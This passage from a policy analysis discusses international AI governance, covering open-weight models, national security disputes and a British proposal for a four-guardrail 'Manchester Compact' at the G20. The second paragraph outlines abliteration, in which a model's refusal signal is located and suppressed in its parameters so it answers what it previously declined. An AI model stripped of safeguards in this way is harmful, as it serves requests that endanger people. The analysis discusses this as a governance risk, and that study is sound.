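China encourages developers to release their models openly, and Delangue made a similar case to the Council. He warned that powerful AI could favour attackers over defenders and leave a few companies and countries far ahead of the rest. A university in Nairobi can study an open-weight model, adapt it to local languages and keep using it if relations with the developer's country break down. The university cannot be sure of doing any of this with a model it can reach only through an American company's website.

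The drawback of open weights is that anyone can remove the model's safeguards. In one method, called abliteration, a user finds the internal signal associated with refusals and edits the model's parameters to suppress it, so the model answers questions it previously declined. In Paris, developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of dealing with it while keeping the benefits of open-weight development, but they did not commit to any particular test or safeguard before releasing weights.

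#### Commercial secrets and national security

Delangue's proposal to make companies share full agent traces would reveal trade secrets and attack methods along with evidence about incidents, so governments that host developers have economic and security reasons to resist it.

At a parliamentary committee hearing in Britain on 30 November, the MP Liam Byrne pointed out to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. He asked whether the companies would accept the principles Burnham was proposing. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham replied that he had spoken to leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed. Companies that want governments to intervene may still want to keep their evidence private.

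National security is harder to limit, because each government decides what the term covers. China complains that others use it too broadly. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that Fu warned a Council debate on 24 November against "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers. But China also restricts what its companies may give to foreign authorities, so its own rules could block an international inquiry.

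*'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Burnham used his first UN speech both to announce a British AI defence partnership with the United States and to promote global rules that Trump rejects. Working closely with Washington gives Britain information that most countries lack, but it could also make other governments wonder whether Britain would share a warning that embarrassed its ally.

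### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to settle some of these disputes through the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over from the United States. He set out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" at the same committee session on 30 November. The night before, the AI Security Institute had warned him by letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, although the institute was "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

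Burnham also told the committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase could come from victims getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

The compact would rest on four guardrails:

| Guardrail | What it would mean | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How much evidence of control a developer needs, and what happens if it has none |
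| Transparency | Governments and the public learn about risks; developers report incidents quickly | Which incidents, how quickly, and whether foreign governments get the reports |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Who chooses the experts and what they may see |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | How to treat open-weight models, and who counts as a bad actor |

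Of the four guardrails, countries already agree most about control. Russia accepted it at the Security Council, and in November, according to Bessent, the United States and China agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The other three will be harder to negotiate because they involve companies' secrets or governments' power over one another.

Burnham's spoken version of the third guardrail was stronger than the written one from the Prime Minister's Office. He told MPs he wanted "independent verification", with experts "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The written version mentions only that independent experts can check developers, without using the word "verification" or proposing to place experts inside companies. Embedded experts could see models during training and internal use, before release. But they could lose some independence by working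 beside the same people every day, and a company might hesitate to admit experts chosen by a foreign government.

The fourth guardrail could divide Britain from China and from companies such as Hugging Face. Burnham wants developers to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which is impossible if anyone can download them. Britain could reduce the conflict by applying the principle only to models that a test shows to have dangerous abilities, but the proposal contains no such test.

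Some of the detail may come from the international standards that the AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami. Countries could agree on technical standards even if they could not agree on a treaty. For example, they might agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability, with each country deciding for itself how to act on the score. That would suit the American and Russian preference for national authority and still let governments compare results.

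Burnham seems to have chosen his language with the US government in mind. He said he was using "President Trump's phrase" when he called the four points a start on global guardrails. The points don't include an international institution, fines or a duty to admit foreign inspectors. The proposal therefore avoids the sharpest disagreement at the Security Council, but it leaves out the institution that the leaders behind the Call for Control wanted UN members to explore.

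Choosing the G20 has similar advantages and drawbacks. The G20 brings the United States, China, Russia and India into one negotiation, which neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration did. But it works by consensus, so any of them could weaken the text. Norway, Singapore and Kenya, which all supported the Call, are not members in their own right and would need an invitation.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to take part. Without them, a compact would have much the same limits as the Paris Declaration, which Britain has already signed.
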